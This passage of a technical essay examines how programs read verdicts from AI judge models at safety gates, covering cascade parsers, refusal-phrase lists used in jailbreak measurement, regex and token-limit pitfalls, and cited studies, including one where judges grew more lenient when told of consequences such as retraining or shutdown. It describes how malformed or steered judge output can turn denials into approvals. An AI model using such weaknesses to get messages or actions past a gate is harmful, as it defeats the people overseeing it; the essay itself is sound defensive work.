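If the judge writes "Verdict: not safe", the first stage finds no UNSAFE on that line, finds SAFE, and accepts the answer as safe. The second stage, which has a pattern for "not safe", never runs. Swapping the two stages would fix this case. More generally, a later stage cannot correct an earlier one, because it only receives the answers that the earlier stage could not classify.

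The score stage relies on a scale that the prompt does not define. A judge might give a 1 because a response is dangerous or because it is useless, and might give a 5 to the most dangerous response. The results suggest that judges mixed up safety and quality. The researchers expected every refusal to count as SAFE, and almost all of them did on two collections of harmful requests. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions where refusing is merely unhelpful, 55% to 77% of refusals counted as UNSAFE in the three judges' baseline results. The published figures do not show which stage produced these verdicts, so the confusion may lie in the verdict lines themselves.

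The last stage sends the first model's prose to a second model and asks for one of two labels. This is the non-minimalist code that Momot and colleagues warn about. The second model can misjudge the answer or be influenced by text quoted in it, and its reply also needs a parser.

Gupta and colleagues report that the cascade found a verdict in all 18,240 cases. The final stage cannot return "unreadable", so this figure measures only how often the cascade returned something, and a parser that chose verdicts at random would also reach 100%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. For the judge DeepSeek-R1, the table covers 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements made under the three prompts that mentioned consequences. On MT-Bench, it lists only nine to 13 responses per condition instead of 80, and omits two of the four types of response. Failed calls to the model might explain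 the gap, but the paper states that no judgement required exclusion.

The main finding was an average shift towards leniency of between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points, or about three to five verdicts in a group of 150. The largest shift, from 33.1% to 23.3% UNSAFE, was about 15 verdicts. The parser could have produced some of this shift if the warnings changed the judges' wording, for example from "UNSAFE" to "not safe", because it would record the new wording as leniency. Parsing mistakes that were the same under every prompt would not create a difference, because each response is compared with itself. Changes in wording probably don't explain the whole shift, since the prompt prescribed a verdict line and the averages for all three judges moved in the same direction. Reading the changed verdicts by hand would show how many the parser misread.

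### A cascade that can give up

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as graders. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and had to answer CORRECT or INCORRECT. It had either ten tokens for a one-word verdict or up to 8,192 tokens to reason before giving the verdict in a marked box. The parser tried six rules in a fixed order. Unlike the cascade that ends with GPT-4o-mini, it could also return "Undefined", which the paper counted as a wrong answer when calculating accuracy.

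This third outcome lets the researchers publish the share of answers the parser could read. Each figure in the table is based on 64,824 judgements.

| Judge | Readable, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Readable, 8,192 tokens | Accuracy, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 94.02% | 43.15% | 97.41% | 65.53% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.06% | 67.92% | 95.31% | 76.37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.99% | 77.45% | 99.94% | 86.62% |
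| Phi-4 | 99.98% | 89.55% | 100.00% | 87.17% |

A judge can be inaccurate even when the parser can read nearly all of its answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 both gave readable ten-token answers almost every time, yet their accuracy differs by 12 points. With more room to reason, Qwen3-0.6B gave fewer readable answers and was right more often. The parser failed on about 3,900 of LLaMA-3.2-1B's ten-token answers, and fewer than half of the readable ones were right.

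The readable share also doesn't show whether a parser reads answers correctly. Suppose a careless parser searched for "correct" and so read every "incorrect" as "correct". Its readable share would be 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in this test, the two models whose solutions the judges graded solve 95.45% and 82.49% of the problems. The parser's accuracy there would be about 89%, the average of the two success rates, even with a perfect judge. Nothing suggests that Laddha and colleagues made this mistake, and their best judges score above 98% on GSM8K. But when few solutions are wrong, fairly high accuracy is poor evidence that a parser can recognise a denial.

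The same limitation affects one of their comparisons. Phi-4's quick verdicts were 2.38 points more accurate than its reasoned ones. The researchers attribute such gaps mainly to the type of task, and their results support this, since reasoning tended to help on common-sense questions and hurt on mathematics. But a long answer also gives the parser more chances to pick the wrong word, and such errors would not change the share of answers counted as readable. Having people read the verdicts in a sample of long answers would show how much of the gap comes from the parser.

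### What a fallback costs at a live gate

A fallback that makes sense in research can be a bad choice for a gate. In a study, an unreadable answer is lost data, and a few misread verdicts change an average only slightly. But a denial misread as approval at a gate lets through the message or action that the judge rejected.

Adding a stage to a cascade can expand the set of answers it accepts but never shrink it. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 answers mean deny. The first stage classifies 9,700 of them and misreads one in a thousand, or about ten, as allow. The fallbacks classify the other 300 and misread one in twelve, or 25. They handle only 3% of the answers but cause more than 70% of the wrong allows. An attacker can increase the number of wrong allows with text that leads the judge to abandon its usual format, because more answers then reach the less accurate fallbacks.

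A gate can keep some of the convenience of keyword searches at much lower risk if its fallbacks can only deny, because no fallback can then turn an odd answer into an allow. A pattern that recognises "not safe" can still label the denial correctly in the logs. The developer should also record which stage classified each answer, because a sudden rise in the use of fallbacks may mean that the provider has changed the model or that somebody is probing the gate.

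### Lists of refusal phrases

Some programs search a chatbot's reply for signs of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", instead of a verdict. If they find none, they count the reply as compliance. Researchers have often measured jailbreaks this way. An influential early example is the code that Zou, Wang and colleagues released in 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a study of automatically generated jailbreaks. The code counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the phrases on a list. This method is fast and costs almost nothing, and it worked acceptably while chatbots refused in a few stock phrases.

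Such a list works like Parser C in the email example. The code recognises one outcome and treats all other text as the opposite one, so it counts a refusal as compliance whenever the wording isn't on the list. One refusal used in Gupta and colleagues' study, written by GPT-4o-mini, begins "I'm not able to provide detailed information". A list that contains "I cannot" and "I can't" but not "I'm not able to" would miss it.

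Keyword lists have larger gaps when refusals come in other languages. NeMo Guardrails can send its stock refusal in nine languages, depending on the language of the user's message. An English list that recognises "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" would miss the German version, "Es tut mir leid, darauf kann ich nicht antworten", and the other seven. Apostrophes can also cause misses. NVIDIA's documentation prints the English sentence with curly apostrophes in one place and straight ones in another, and an exact search for one form does not find the other. The program also counts empty and garbled replies as compliance, because they contain no refusal phrase.

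These mistakes make attacks look more successful than they are, but others make them look less successful. "I'm sorry you're having trouble. Here is how to do it" can be counted as a refusal because it contains an apology, even though the chatbot complies. Adding phrases to the list catches more unusual refusals but also mislabels more harmful replies as refusals. The word "illegal", for instance, matches some refusals but also many replies in which the chatbot warns that the request is illegal and then answers it in full.

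The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out, so comparisons between models are risky. Suppose two chatbots refuse the same requests, but one uses stock apologies and the other explains its reasons in different words each time. A phrase list will make the second look easier to jailbreak. A defence that only adds an apology to the start of every reply will appear to stop every attack. To measure these errors, researchers have to compare the list's results with human labels for the same replies, separately for each model and language.

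Even a perfect keyword list would detect only refusals, and many uses need to detect harm instead. A reply that complies can be harmless because it is too vague to use or because the request was innocent. WildGuard reports refusal and harm on separate lines. When the program itself supplies the refusal, as NeMo Guardrails does after a block, it already has the decision and doesn't need to search the text.

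Researchers also search a model's reasoning for listed phrases. Gupta and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge and searched its reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences mentioned in its prompt. Their five groups of phrases included "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "my score". They found no match in 4,560 judgements and concluded that the judge became more lenient without any explicit sign in its reasoning.

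The list also contains everyday words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". At least a few of these should turn up by chance in thousands of passages about harmful requests. A count of zero therefore suggests that the search may have run on missing or incomplete text, since an empty passage also produces no matches. The researchers could check this by running the search on a passage known to contain a listed phrase and by reading some of the reasoning themselves.

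## Requiring the whole answer to equal one word

A keyword search checks only part of an answer. The gate can instead compare the entire answer with one agreed word and deny whenever the two differ. This takes one line of code and prevents all the wrong allows in the email tables above, but it also holds back some messages that the judge clearly approved.

### Four rules and eleven answers

The judge in the email example should write SAFE or UNSAFE. Each of these four Python functions returns True for "allow" and False for "deny":

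```python
import re

def substring(answer):
    return "safe" in answer.lower()

def whole_word(answer):
    return re.search(r"\bsafe\b", answer.lower()) is not None

def label_at_start(answer):
    text = answer.strip().lower()
    return text == "safe" or text.startswith("safe ")

def whole_answer(answer):
    return answer.strip().lower() == "safe"
```

`lower()` converts text to lowercase, `strip()` removes whitespace from both ends, and `\b` matches the edge of a word. The third function allows the bare label, or the label followed by a space and anything else. The zeph-sanitizer library uses this kind of rule.

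| Judge's answer | Right decision | Substring | Whole word | Label at start | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| UNSAFE | deny | allow (wrong) | deny | deny | deny |
| Not safe. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
| SAFE only if the attachment is removed | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | deny |
| Safe-looking, but it gives a home address. | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
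| SAFE (new line) Correction: UNSAFE | deny | allow (wrong) | allow (wrong) | deny | deny |
| (empty) | deny | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Safe. | allow | allow | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) |
| `**SAFE**` (bold type) | allow | allow | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) |
| Verdict: SAFE | allow | allow | allow | deny (wrong) | deny (wrong) |
| SAFE - no personal data found | allow | allow | allow | allow | deny (wrong) |

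Whole-word matching corrects only one of the five wrong allows, the one for UNSAFE, and still allows "Not safe." Requiring the label at the start denies answers with a negation before the label but still allows those with a condition after it. Only the last function compares the whole answer with the label, so an extra word anywhere leads to a deny.

The third rule also depends on a detail that a later edit could easily change. It denies the two-line answer only because a line break is not a space. If a colleague rewrote the function to compare the answer's first word with "safe", which looks like the same rule, the gate would send that email.

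Whole-answer equality produces no false allows in the table, but it wrongly denies four of the five approvals. The strings are deliberately awkward, so this proportion doesn't show how often a real judge would cause a false denial.

### What each clean-up step lets in

The last function trims the answer and ignores case before comparing it, and both steps enlarge the accept set. Without them, the set would contain only the string "safe". Ignoring case raises that to 16 strings, because each of the four letters can be upper or lower case, and trimming makes the set unlimited, because any amount of blank space can surround the word. A large accept set is harmless if every string in it means allow, so a developer can judge each clean-up step by whether it adds any string that doesn't.

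**Trimming** passes this test, since blank space around a word doesn't change its meaning, but what counts as blank varies between programming languages. JavaScript's `trim()` removes the byte order mark, an invisible character that some programs put at the start of a text, while Python's `strip()` doesn't. A team that tests its parser in Python and runs the gate in JavaScript can therefore get different decisions for the same answer. Neither function removes a zero-width space, so an answer may look like SAFE and still fail the comparison.

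**Ignoring letter case** is nearly as harmless. Python's `upper()` turns the German letter ß into SS, so a parser that capitalizes the answer before comparing it would accept "paß" as PASS, though a judge is unlikely to write that. In Java, the result of changing case can depend on the computer's language setting. Under Turkish rules, the lowercase form of I has no dot, so VALID becomes "valıd", which doesn't match "valid". A gate could therefore deny everything on a server with the Turkish setting and work normally on another.

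**Removing punctuation** is riskier. Deleting a single full stop at the end adds only "SAFE." and similar strings. Some developers go further and delete everything except letters, which turns all of these into an approval:

- "SAFE?", which is a question
- "!SAFE", which means "not safe" in many programming languages
- `~~SAFE~~`, which many chat programs display as crossed-out text
- "SAFE: 0%", which gives safety the lowest possible score

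**Unicode normalisation** replaces different encodings of a character with a standard one. The mildest form, NFC, does this for characters such as é, which can be encoded as one symbol or as e followed by an accent. A stronger form, NFKC, also converts the full-width letters common in East Asian text and bold mathematical letters into ordinary ones. Neither converts the Cyrillic А into the Latin A it resembles. NFKC would let the gate accept SAFE in full-width letters, which still means allow, but few judges will write that, so most gates can omit this step.

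Omitting a clean-up step is safe only because the parser allows nothing but an explicit approval. If it searched for UNSAFE and allowed everything else, every variant of UNSAFE that the clean-up failed to convert would be a false allow.

A short list of exact answers covers frequent harmless variants without a general rule for punctuation:

```python
ALLOWED = {"safe", "safe.", "**safe**", "verdict: safe"}

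def listed_answer(answer):
    return answer.strip().lower() in ALLOWED
```

This function corrects three of the four false denials in the table and adds no false allows. It can't correct "SAFE - no personal data found", because the judge could word the reason in countless ways. For that answer, the developer has to change the prompt or give the reason a separate field.

### Regular expressions that look like equality

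Many developers write the comparison as a regular expression, and several common patterns check less than they appear to. Python's `match()`, for instance, checks only that the text begins with the pattern, so in a verdict parser `re.match("SAFE", answer)` allows "SAFEGUARDS are missing". The blog post *Python* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a function that should accept only six-digit train numbers but also accepts "345071-in-abbey-wood". The post recommends `fullmatch()`, which requires the entire text to match, but its corrected function, as printed, still calls `match()`.

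The name `re.match()` adds to the confusion, because in JavaScript and Ruby "match" means finding the pattern anywhere. Python 3.15, due in October 2026, adds the clearer name `prefixmatch()` for the same behaviour. Existing code will keep running as before, including code with this bug. *Soft-deprecating re.match()* gives a setting that makes Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes, report every use of the old name.

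Developers can also mark the start and end of the text in the pattern itself, usually with `^` and `$`. According to Python's *re*, the reference page for the language's regular expressions, `$` matches at the end of the text or just before a line break at the end. So `^pi$` is not quite equivalent to a full match for "pi", although the article lists it as such. sethmlarson.dev's *Use “\A...\z”, not “^...$” with Python regular expressions* (2026) gives the example of `^Hello$`, which accepts "Hello" with or without a final line break. This is harmless for the verdict, since SAFE followed by a line break still means allow, but it can cause trouble if the program later uses the untrimmed answer, for example to look up an action in a table.

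Multi-line mode is more dangerous. It makes `^` and `$` match at the start and end of every line, and most regular-expression software offers it as an option, according to Regular-Expressions.info's *Quick Start*. In this mode, `^SAFE$` accepts any answer with a line that reads SAFE, even if the other lines contain objections to the email. The judge could produce that line by quoting a customer's message. In Ruby, `^` and `$` always work this way, and *A Common Gotcha When Using Ruby Regexps For Input Validation* (2012) reports that many projects overlooked this despite a clear warning in the documentation of Rails, a popular Ruby framework.

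Rails recommended `\A` and `\Z` instead, which mark the start and end of the whole text. On a Python mailing list, MRAB (2009), in *Regex for Python 2.7*, noted that `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text in Python, but also matches before a final line break in Perl, where the strict version is a lowercase `\z`. Python accepts `\z` from version 3.14. A developer who copies a pattern unchanged from one language to another can therefore change which answers it accepts.

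Allowing more than one word can introduce another mistake. In `^SAFE|ALLOW$`, the vertical bar separates two complete patterns, so the start marker `^` applies only to SAFE and the end marker `$` only to ALLOW. The pattern therefore accepts "SAFE only if the attachment is removed" and "DISALLOW". Putting parentheses around the two words, as in `^(SAFE|ALLOW)$`, fixes this.

Python defines `\b` as the boundary between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and any other character. Whole-word matching therefore finds "safe" in "non-safe" and "un-safe", but not in "not_safe". A parser that allows any answer containing the whole word "safe" would allow the first two and deny the third, although all three mean denial.

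Python reads `"\b"` in an ordinary string as a backspace character, so the string needs an r in front of it, as in the code above. Without the r, a gate that searches for "safe" denies everything and somebody soon complains, but a parser that allows unless it finds "unsafe" allows everything, and there may be no complaints.

None of these problems arises with `==`, the ordinary comparison of two strings. A one-word verdict doesn't need a regular expression.

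### Choosing the two labels

DISALLOW contains ALLOW, and UNSAFE contains SAFE, but the overlap is harmless when the whole answer must equal one label. Labels that don't contain each other are still worth choosing, because someone may later search the answers for a label instead. A colleague may write a quick script that counts approvals in the logs, or replace the equality check with a search after users complain about false denials.

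Good labels alone, such as ALLOW and BLOCK, don't make a keyword search reliable, because a judge that should write BLOCK may write a synonym such as DISALLOW, which contains ALLOW.

A rare code word, such as an invented string of letters, would almost never occur by accident. But it adds little protection when the parser already compares the whole answer, and it could cause more false denials if the judge miscopies it. The system also can't rely on the code staying secret, because the judge may reveal it in an explanation or an error message.

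The allow label should also not be a word that would naturally begin an answer that means deny. A one-word label can't fully avoid this, because a token limit can cut "SAFE only if the attachment is removed" to exactly "SAFE". The equality check is therefore only meaningful if the answer wasn't cut off.

### Two strict rules in use

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, compares the whole answer when a person is asked for approval. Before an agent uses a tool, for example to delete files, the program can pause and ask a person. The default function that reads the reply, documented in *strands.interventions.actions*, approves only the Boolean value True and the words "y" and "yes", ignoring capitalization and surrounding whitespace. It therefore rejects "Yes, but keep the logs", which is correct because the program has no way to keep the logs.

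Developers can substitute a stricter rule. The example in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* approves the action only if the person types "confirm". It checks that the reply is text and ignores capitalization. Unlike the default, it doesn't trim spaces from the reply, so a space after "confirm" cancels the action.

An optional setting also accepts "T" or "trust", which approves the current action and all later uses of that tool in the session, unless the developer has excluded the tool. One-letter replies are quick to type, but T is next to Y on an English keyboard, so a slip can turn a one-time approval into one that lasts for the session.

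Denying by default does little harm here, because the person can see that the action did not run and can answer again. The same function would work for a judge's answer, but a judge won't answer again after the program rejects its "Yes."

A benchmark for judges offers a more tolerant model. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, asked 12 models to compare pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each of five criteria, such as relevance and safety, the judge had to write A, B or Tie after the name of the criterion. The parser accepts some variation in form, including "Response A" for A and "A/B/Tie: B" for B. It treats the following as invalid:

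- a missing, ambiguous or contradictory verdict
- a template that the judge copied without filling in, such as "A/B/Tie" or "B/Tie"
- an answer of more than 10,000 characters

The parser never infers a verdict from free text, and a labelled explanation after the verdict can't override it. The researchers count an invalid verdict as an error when they calculate how well a judge agrees with people.

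The rule about copied templates also matters for gates. A judge told to answer "SAFE or UNSAFE" may repeat that whole phrase instead of choosing one word. Substring matching, whole-word matching and the rule for a label at the start would all treat that reply as approval.

PRIMEAPE's parser accepts variations in form without guessing at meaning, whereas the cascade in Gupta and colleagues' study ends by asking another model. However, PRIMEAPE's researchers refined their rules by examining the judges' output, while a gate's rules have to handle answers that nobody has seen yet. The researchers also didn't have to worry about someone searching for an answer that their rules would misread.

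### How many good answers strict parsers reject

Mikhailov and colleagues also measured how often judges followed the requested format exactly, which can be used to estimate how often strict matching would reject a reply. The figures below are averages over the seven languages, from the test in which each call asked about one criterion and the judge was to write only the verdict line.

| Judge | Exact format | Verdict readable by the tolerant parser | Difference, in points |
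|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0% | 94.2% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 99.8% | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 94.0% | 39.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.1% | 69.3% | 61.2 |
| Average of all 12 judges | 74.4% | 91.7% | 17.3 |

On average, a strict parser would have rejected about a quarter of the answers, and the tolerant parser could read roughly two thirds of the rejected ones. If approvals at an email gate broke the required format as often, the gate would hold back 50 of 10,000 approved messages with GPT-5, about 2,600 with the average judge and about 9,200 with Phi-4-mini. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and a gate that uses one language and a simpler format may hold back fewer of them.

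Claude Sonnet 4 probably missed the exact format more because it added extra text than because it had difficulty with the format. Its exact-format rate rose from 72.9% to 99.9% when the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict and the format check allowed one.

A larger test of open models found even wider differences. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models questions from 15 benchmarks and told them to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A regular expression parser searched for that phrase. The models were answering exam-style questions, not giving safety verdicts, but the parser had the same task of finding a short result in a prescribed form. The table gives the share of answers in which it found no such result.

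| Model | ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6% | 6.3% | 54.1% | 70.0% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.0% | 16.2% | 43.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 34.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0% | 25.4% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 16.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, 29 of the 36 models had failure rates below 1%, so EuroLLM 1.7B's rate of 97.6% is an extreme case. Small size alone doesn't explain it, because the smaller Qwen-3 0.6B had no failures there. The task matters at least as much as the model, since Llama-3 70B always used the required phrase on ARC-Challenge and never on the AIME problems. The limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some long solutions, but a failure rate on easy texts still doesn't reliably predict the rate on hard ones.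 A team should therefore measure its judge on the kinds of messages its gate will receive.

On multiple-choice questions, after finding the answer phrase, the program required the extracted text to equal the correct letter. Measured this way, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy was 23.8 points lower than under the study's reference labels. Missing phrases accounted for 0.5 points, and answers that the program found but could not match accounted for 23.3. The reference labels came from another language model, which agreed with human annotators in 97.5% of 3,212 checks, so label errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A gate should count an extracted word that equals neither label as unreadable. Otherwise, the parse-failure rate can be close to zero while the equality check rejects a large share of the answers.

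Telling the model to write only the answer can also reduce accuracy. Averaged over all the models, accuracy on GSM8K was 73.6% when they could reason before the final line and 43.1% when they had to respond with that line alone. On ARC-Challenge, the difference was under two points. A one-word verdict is easy to parse but may be less accurate when the decision takes several steps of reasoning.

The most extreme result comes from *When the Ruler is Broken*. Garware and Zisad (2026) trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to name the type and severity of the threat in a security log entry. Their strict parser looked for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type", with a space instead of an underscore, so ignoring capitals did not help. The parser found no threat type in any of the 50 test answers, which made the measured accuracy 0%. With a tolerant parser,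 accuracy on the same answers was 76%. Accuracy on severity was 58% with both parsers, because "Severity" contains no space or underscore.

The parser clearly caused the 0% score, but the 76% doesn't come only from accepting another spelling of the field name. The tolerant parser also converted detailed threat names into broad categories, for example "sql injection - union" into SQL INJECTION. The study did not test the two changes separately, so it doesn't show what the score would have been with only the field name corrected. Garware and Zisad also acknowledge they did not measure how often the tolerant parser credited a wrong answer. The study is good evidence that a trivial mismatch can hide nearly all of a model's ability, but with 50 examples and one small model, it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

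The system had scored 68% in an earlier report. The strict parser followed that report's method, but the researchers had retrained the model from scratch with the same settings. They do not explain why the score fell to zero. The retrained model may have written the field name differently, in which case replacing the model with one trained on the same settings was enough to break the parser.

In the study, the failure raised no error, and the program finished normally and printed a score. A gate with the same fault would deny every message, and employees would notice the missing emails within hours. Garware and Zisad advise researchers to use tolerant parsers for their main results, which makes sense for measuring a model's ability. A gate can follow part of that advice by accepting both "THREAT_TYPE" and "Threat Type" as the field name while still requiring the value to equal one of the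 agreed labels.

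## Extra text, reasoning and cut-off answers

Matching the whole answer against the expected verdict works only if the answer contains nothing else. Many judges add other text, and developers often want them to, because a judge that reasons through a message before deciding may decide better. The parser then has to find the verdict within the answer and handle answers that are cut off before the verdict appears.

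### Text around the verdict

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tests whether 37 chat models keep to each of four answer formats when judging 15 harmless texts, but not whether their verdicts are correct.

| Requested format | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation, then the verdict at the end | inconsistent |
| Verdict in double square brackets, anywhere in the answer | reliable in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
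| JSON object, with other text allowed around it | reliable in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters |
| JSON object and nothing else | consistent in only a few models |

Most of these models could write the object but put something before or after it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that this is usually an introductory sentence or a code fence, the row of marks that makes a chat program display text as code. Models also rename fields, for example from "label" to "classification". The study's parser extracts the object from the surrounding text and converts the variant field names to the expected ones, and it recovered a label from all 72,620 answers.

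Extracting a JSON object from the surrounding text is riskier when the verdict decides whether to allow an action. If the judge quotes a JSON object from a customer's message, the parser has two objects to choose from. The parser can avoid that choice by removing only one known wrapper, such as a code fence around the entire answer, and treating anything else as unreadable.

Extra text can be hard to see, such as the single space after a short JSON object in NVIDIA's example reply from one of its guard models. A JSON library ignores the space, but a string comparison that doesn't trim the reply first would fail.

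Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out the closing bracket, so Biskupski and Kleber made their parser accept answers without it rather than exclude the model. A gate shouldn't accept such answers, because a missing bracket can also mean that the answer was cut off.

A developer may also ask for several verdicts in one answer, since checking ten rules in a single call saves nine calls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with two judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The parser must also check that the answer contains exactly one verdict for each rule, and it must not count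 a missing verdict as a pass.

### Verdict first or verdict last

Because a judge writes its answer one token at a time, an explanation that follows the verdict cannot improve it.

| | Verdict first | Verdict last |
|---|---|---|
| Can the written explanation influence the verdict? | no | yes |
| What does a cut-off remove? | the end of the explanation, including any change of mind | the verdict |
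| What is the parser likely to misread? | an opening word that the explanation contradicts | a provisional or quoted verdict in the explanation |

The evidence is mixed on whether putting the explanation before the verdict improves accuracy. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders on fact-checking questions. Putting the explanation first raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B and LLaDA-8B by 2.8 points each and lowered that of Qwen3-8B by 1.5 points.

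In Zhang and colleagues' tests, putting the verdict before the critique was most accurate in five of eight settings. They suggest that a poor critique written first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict. However, the verdict-first judges also answered "true" more often, which was correct for more of the criteria that an answer met but wrong for more of those it failed. If "true" means allow, this produces more false allows, even where overall accuracy rises. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, not people. One of the judges, gpt-oss-20b, also reasons before it starts its answer, so its verdict follows some reasoning even when it comes before the critique.

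*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation and found that the judges' consistency suffered widely. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' mathematics test, forbidding reasoning lowered accuracy by 30 points. The order of reasoning and verdict probably matters little when the answer is obvious, as in spotting a phone number in an email, and a lot when the judge has to work something out. Deciding whether three harmless details together identify a patient is closer to the second kind of task.

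Putting the verdict first also works only if the judge opens with a verdict and then sticks to it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told small judge models to compare two responses and answer with exactly one character. On technical questions, Qwen3-8B would have opened with one of the labels, X or Y, for both orders of the responses in only 50.6% of pairs. Changing the labels to 1 and 2 raised this to 67.6%, and on a set of shorter, simpler comparisons it was 100%.

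Even a judge that opens with a verdict may argue its way to the other one:

| Judge | Pairs where the conclusion contradicted the opening letter |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15 of 271 (5.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14 of 257 (5.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 285 (2.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 300 |

A parser that reads only the opening letter misses these reversals. All of the judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates may not apply to larger ones. A team can measure its own judge the same way, by letting it keep writing after the opening letter.

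### Reasoning in a separate block

Many newer judges reason in a separate block and then write a short answer, so the reasoning can influence the verdict without being part of the text that the parser compares. Some services return the block in its own field. Others leave it in the answer between two tags, and the program has to remove it before comparing the answer.

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the guard model's output format changes when reasoning is turned on, so a developer who turns it on should also check the parser. The parsing function described in NVIDIA's *output parsers* expects text from which other code has already stripped the reasoning tags.

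Removing the reasoning block fails most easily when the judge never finishes it. Code that deletes everything between an opening and a closing tag finds no closing tag, so it deletes nothing and passes the unfinished reasoning to the parser. A parser that searches for keywords might then find "safe" in "this looks safe so far" and allow the message. A parser that requires the whole answer to equal the allow verdict denies it. The judge may also quote a closing tag from the judged text while reasoning. The code then stops deleting too early and leaves part of the reasoning in the answer, which the equality check also denies.

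Without a separate block, the developer can ask for a fixed closing line. One template in the any-guardrail library's *prompt catalog* requests a brief justification and then a line with "Rating:" and a number in double square brackets, a form that is unlikely to turn up by chance. The email gate could do the same with "Verdict: SAFE" and "Verdict: UNSAFE":

```python
LABELS = {"verdict: safe": "allow", "verdict: unsafe": "deny"}

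def read_verdict(answer, stop_reason):
    if stop_reason != "stop":
        return "unreadable"
    lines = [line.strip() for line in (answer or "").lower().splitlines()]
    lines = [line for line in lines if line]
    found = [line for line in lines if line in LABELS]
    if len(found) != 1 or lines[-1] != found[0]:
        return "unreadable"
    return LABELS[found[0]]
```

The function requires exactly one verdict line, at the very end. If the judge quotes a verdict line from a customer's email and then writes its own, the function finds two and returns "unreadable". But if the judge omits its own verdict and ends with the quoted line, the function accepts that line as the verdict. A one-word answer with the reasoning elsewhere avoids this error.

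### How a token limit becomes a decision

The function first checks the stop reason, a short code that the model's software returns to indicate why the text ended. Without it, the parser can't distinguish a finished answer from one cut off at the length limit.

NVIDIA documents what happens in NeMo Guardrails when a reasoning judge runs out of tokens:

1. The program sends the message to the judge with a limit on the length of the output. If the developer has not set one, the limit is 1,024 tokens.
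2. The judge starts to reason, and every token of reasoning counts towards the limit.
3. At the limit, the software stops the judge, even in the middle of a sentence.
4. The reply has empty content and the stop reason "length".
5. The library logs a warning and hands the empty text to the parser.
6. The parser finds no verdict and returns its default, which is typically "unsafe".

The user gets the same refusal as for a harmful message, although the judge never reached a decision. With a parser that denies only on "unsafe" and allows everything else, the same six steps would end with the message being allowed. The judge is most likely to run out of tokens on messages that need a lot of reasoning, so these cases are not a random sample of the traffic.

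NVIDIA advises developers to choose a limit that fits both the reasoning and the verdict. Some researchers now allow far more than the 2,048 tokens in its example. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave its judges between 128,000 and 131,072 tokens per call and tried up to three times to get a valid judgement. A high limit has little effect when the judge finishes early, but if the judge gets stuck, the user can be left waiting for a very long time.

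A higher token limit also helps some judges more than others. When a judge gave no verdict within 500 tokens, Villuri and colleagues ran it again with a limit of 1,500. The second run produced a verdict in 95% of these cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the new limit without a conclusion.

Even short answers can be unreadable to a parser. The judges in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had to write a single number within 16 tokens. Fewer than 3% of their answers were unreadable, and more than half of those either gave the score in words or reached the token limit before giving it.

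Providers use different names for the same stop reasons, as NVIDIA's *Enum FinishReason* shows:

| Interface | Finished normally | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Chat | stop | length |
| OpenAI Responses | completed | incomplete, with max_output_tokens as the reason |
| Anthropic | end_turn | max_tokens |

A developer might be tempted to reject only answers marked "length". Posts on Google's developer forum show why that is too narrow:

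- Ganwumeng, in *API responsed with no "content" key*, posted a reply with the reason "length" and no content field at all. Code that assumes the field exists would crash. The token counts leave 1,997 tokens unexplained, just under the user's limit of 2,000, and they were probably reasoning.
- JensRoland, in *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, reported replies with no stop reason when the model reached the limit while reasoning. A later answer in the thread describes this as fixed.
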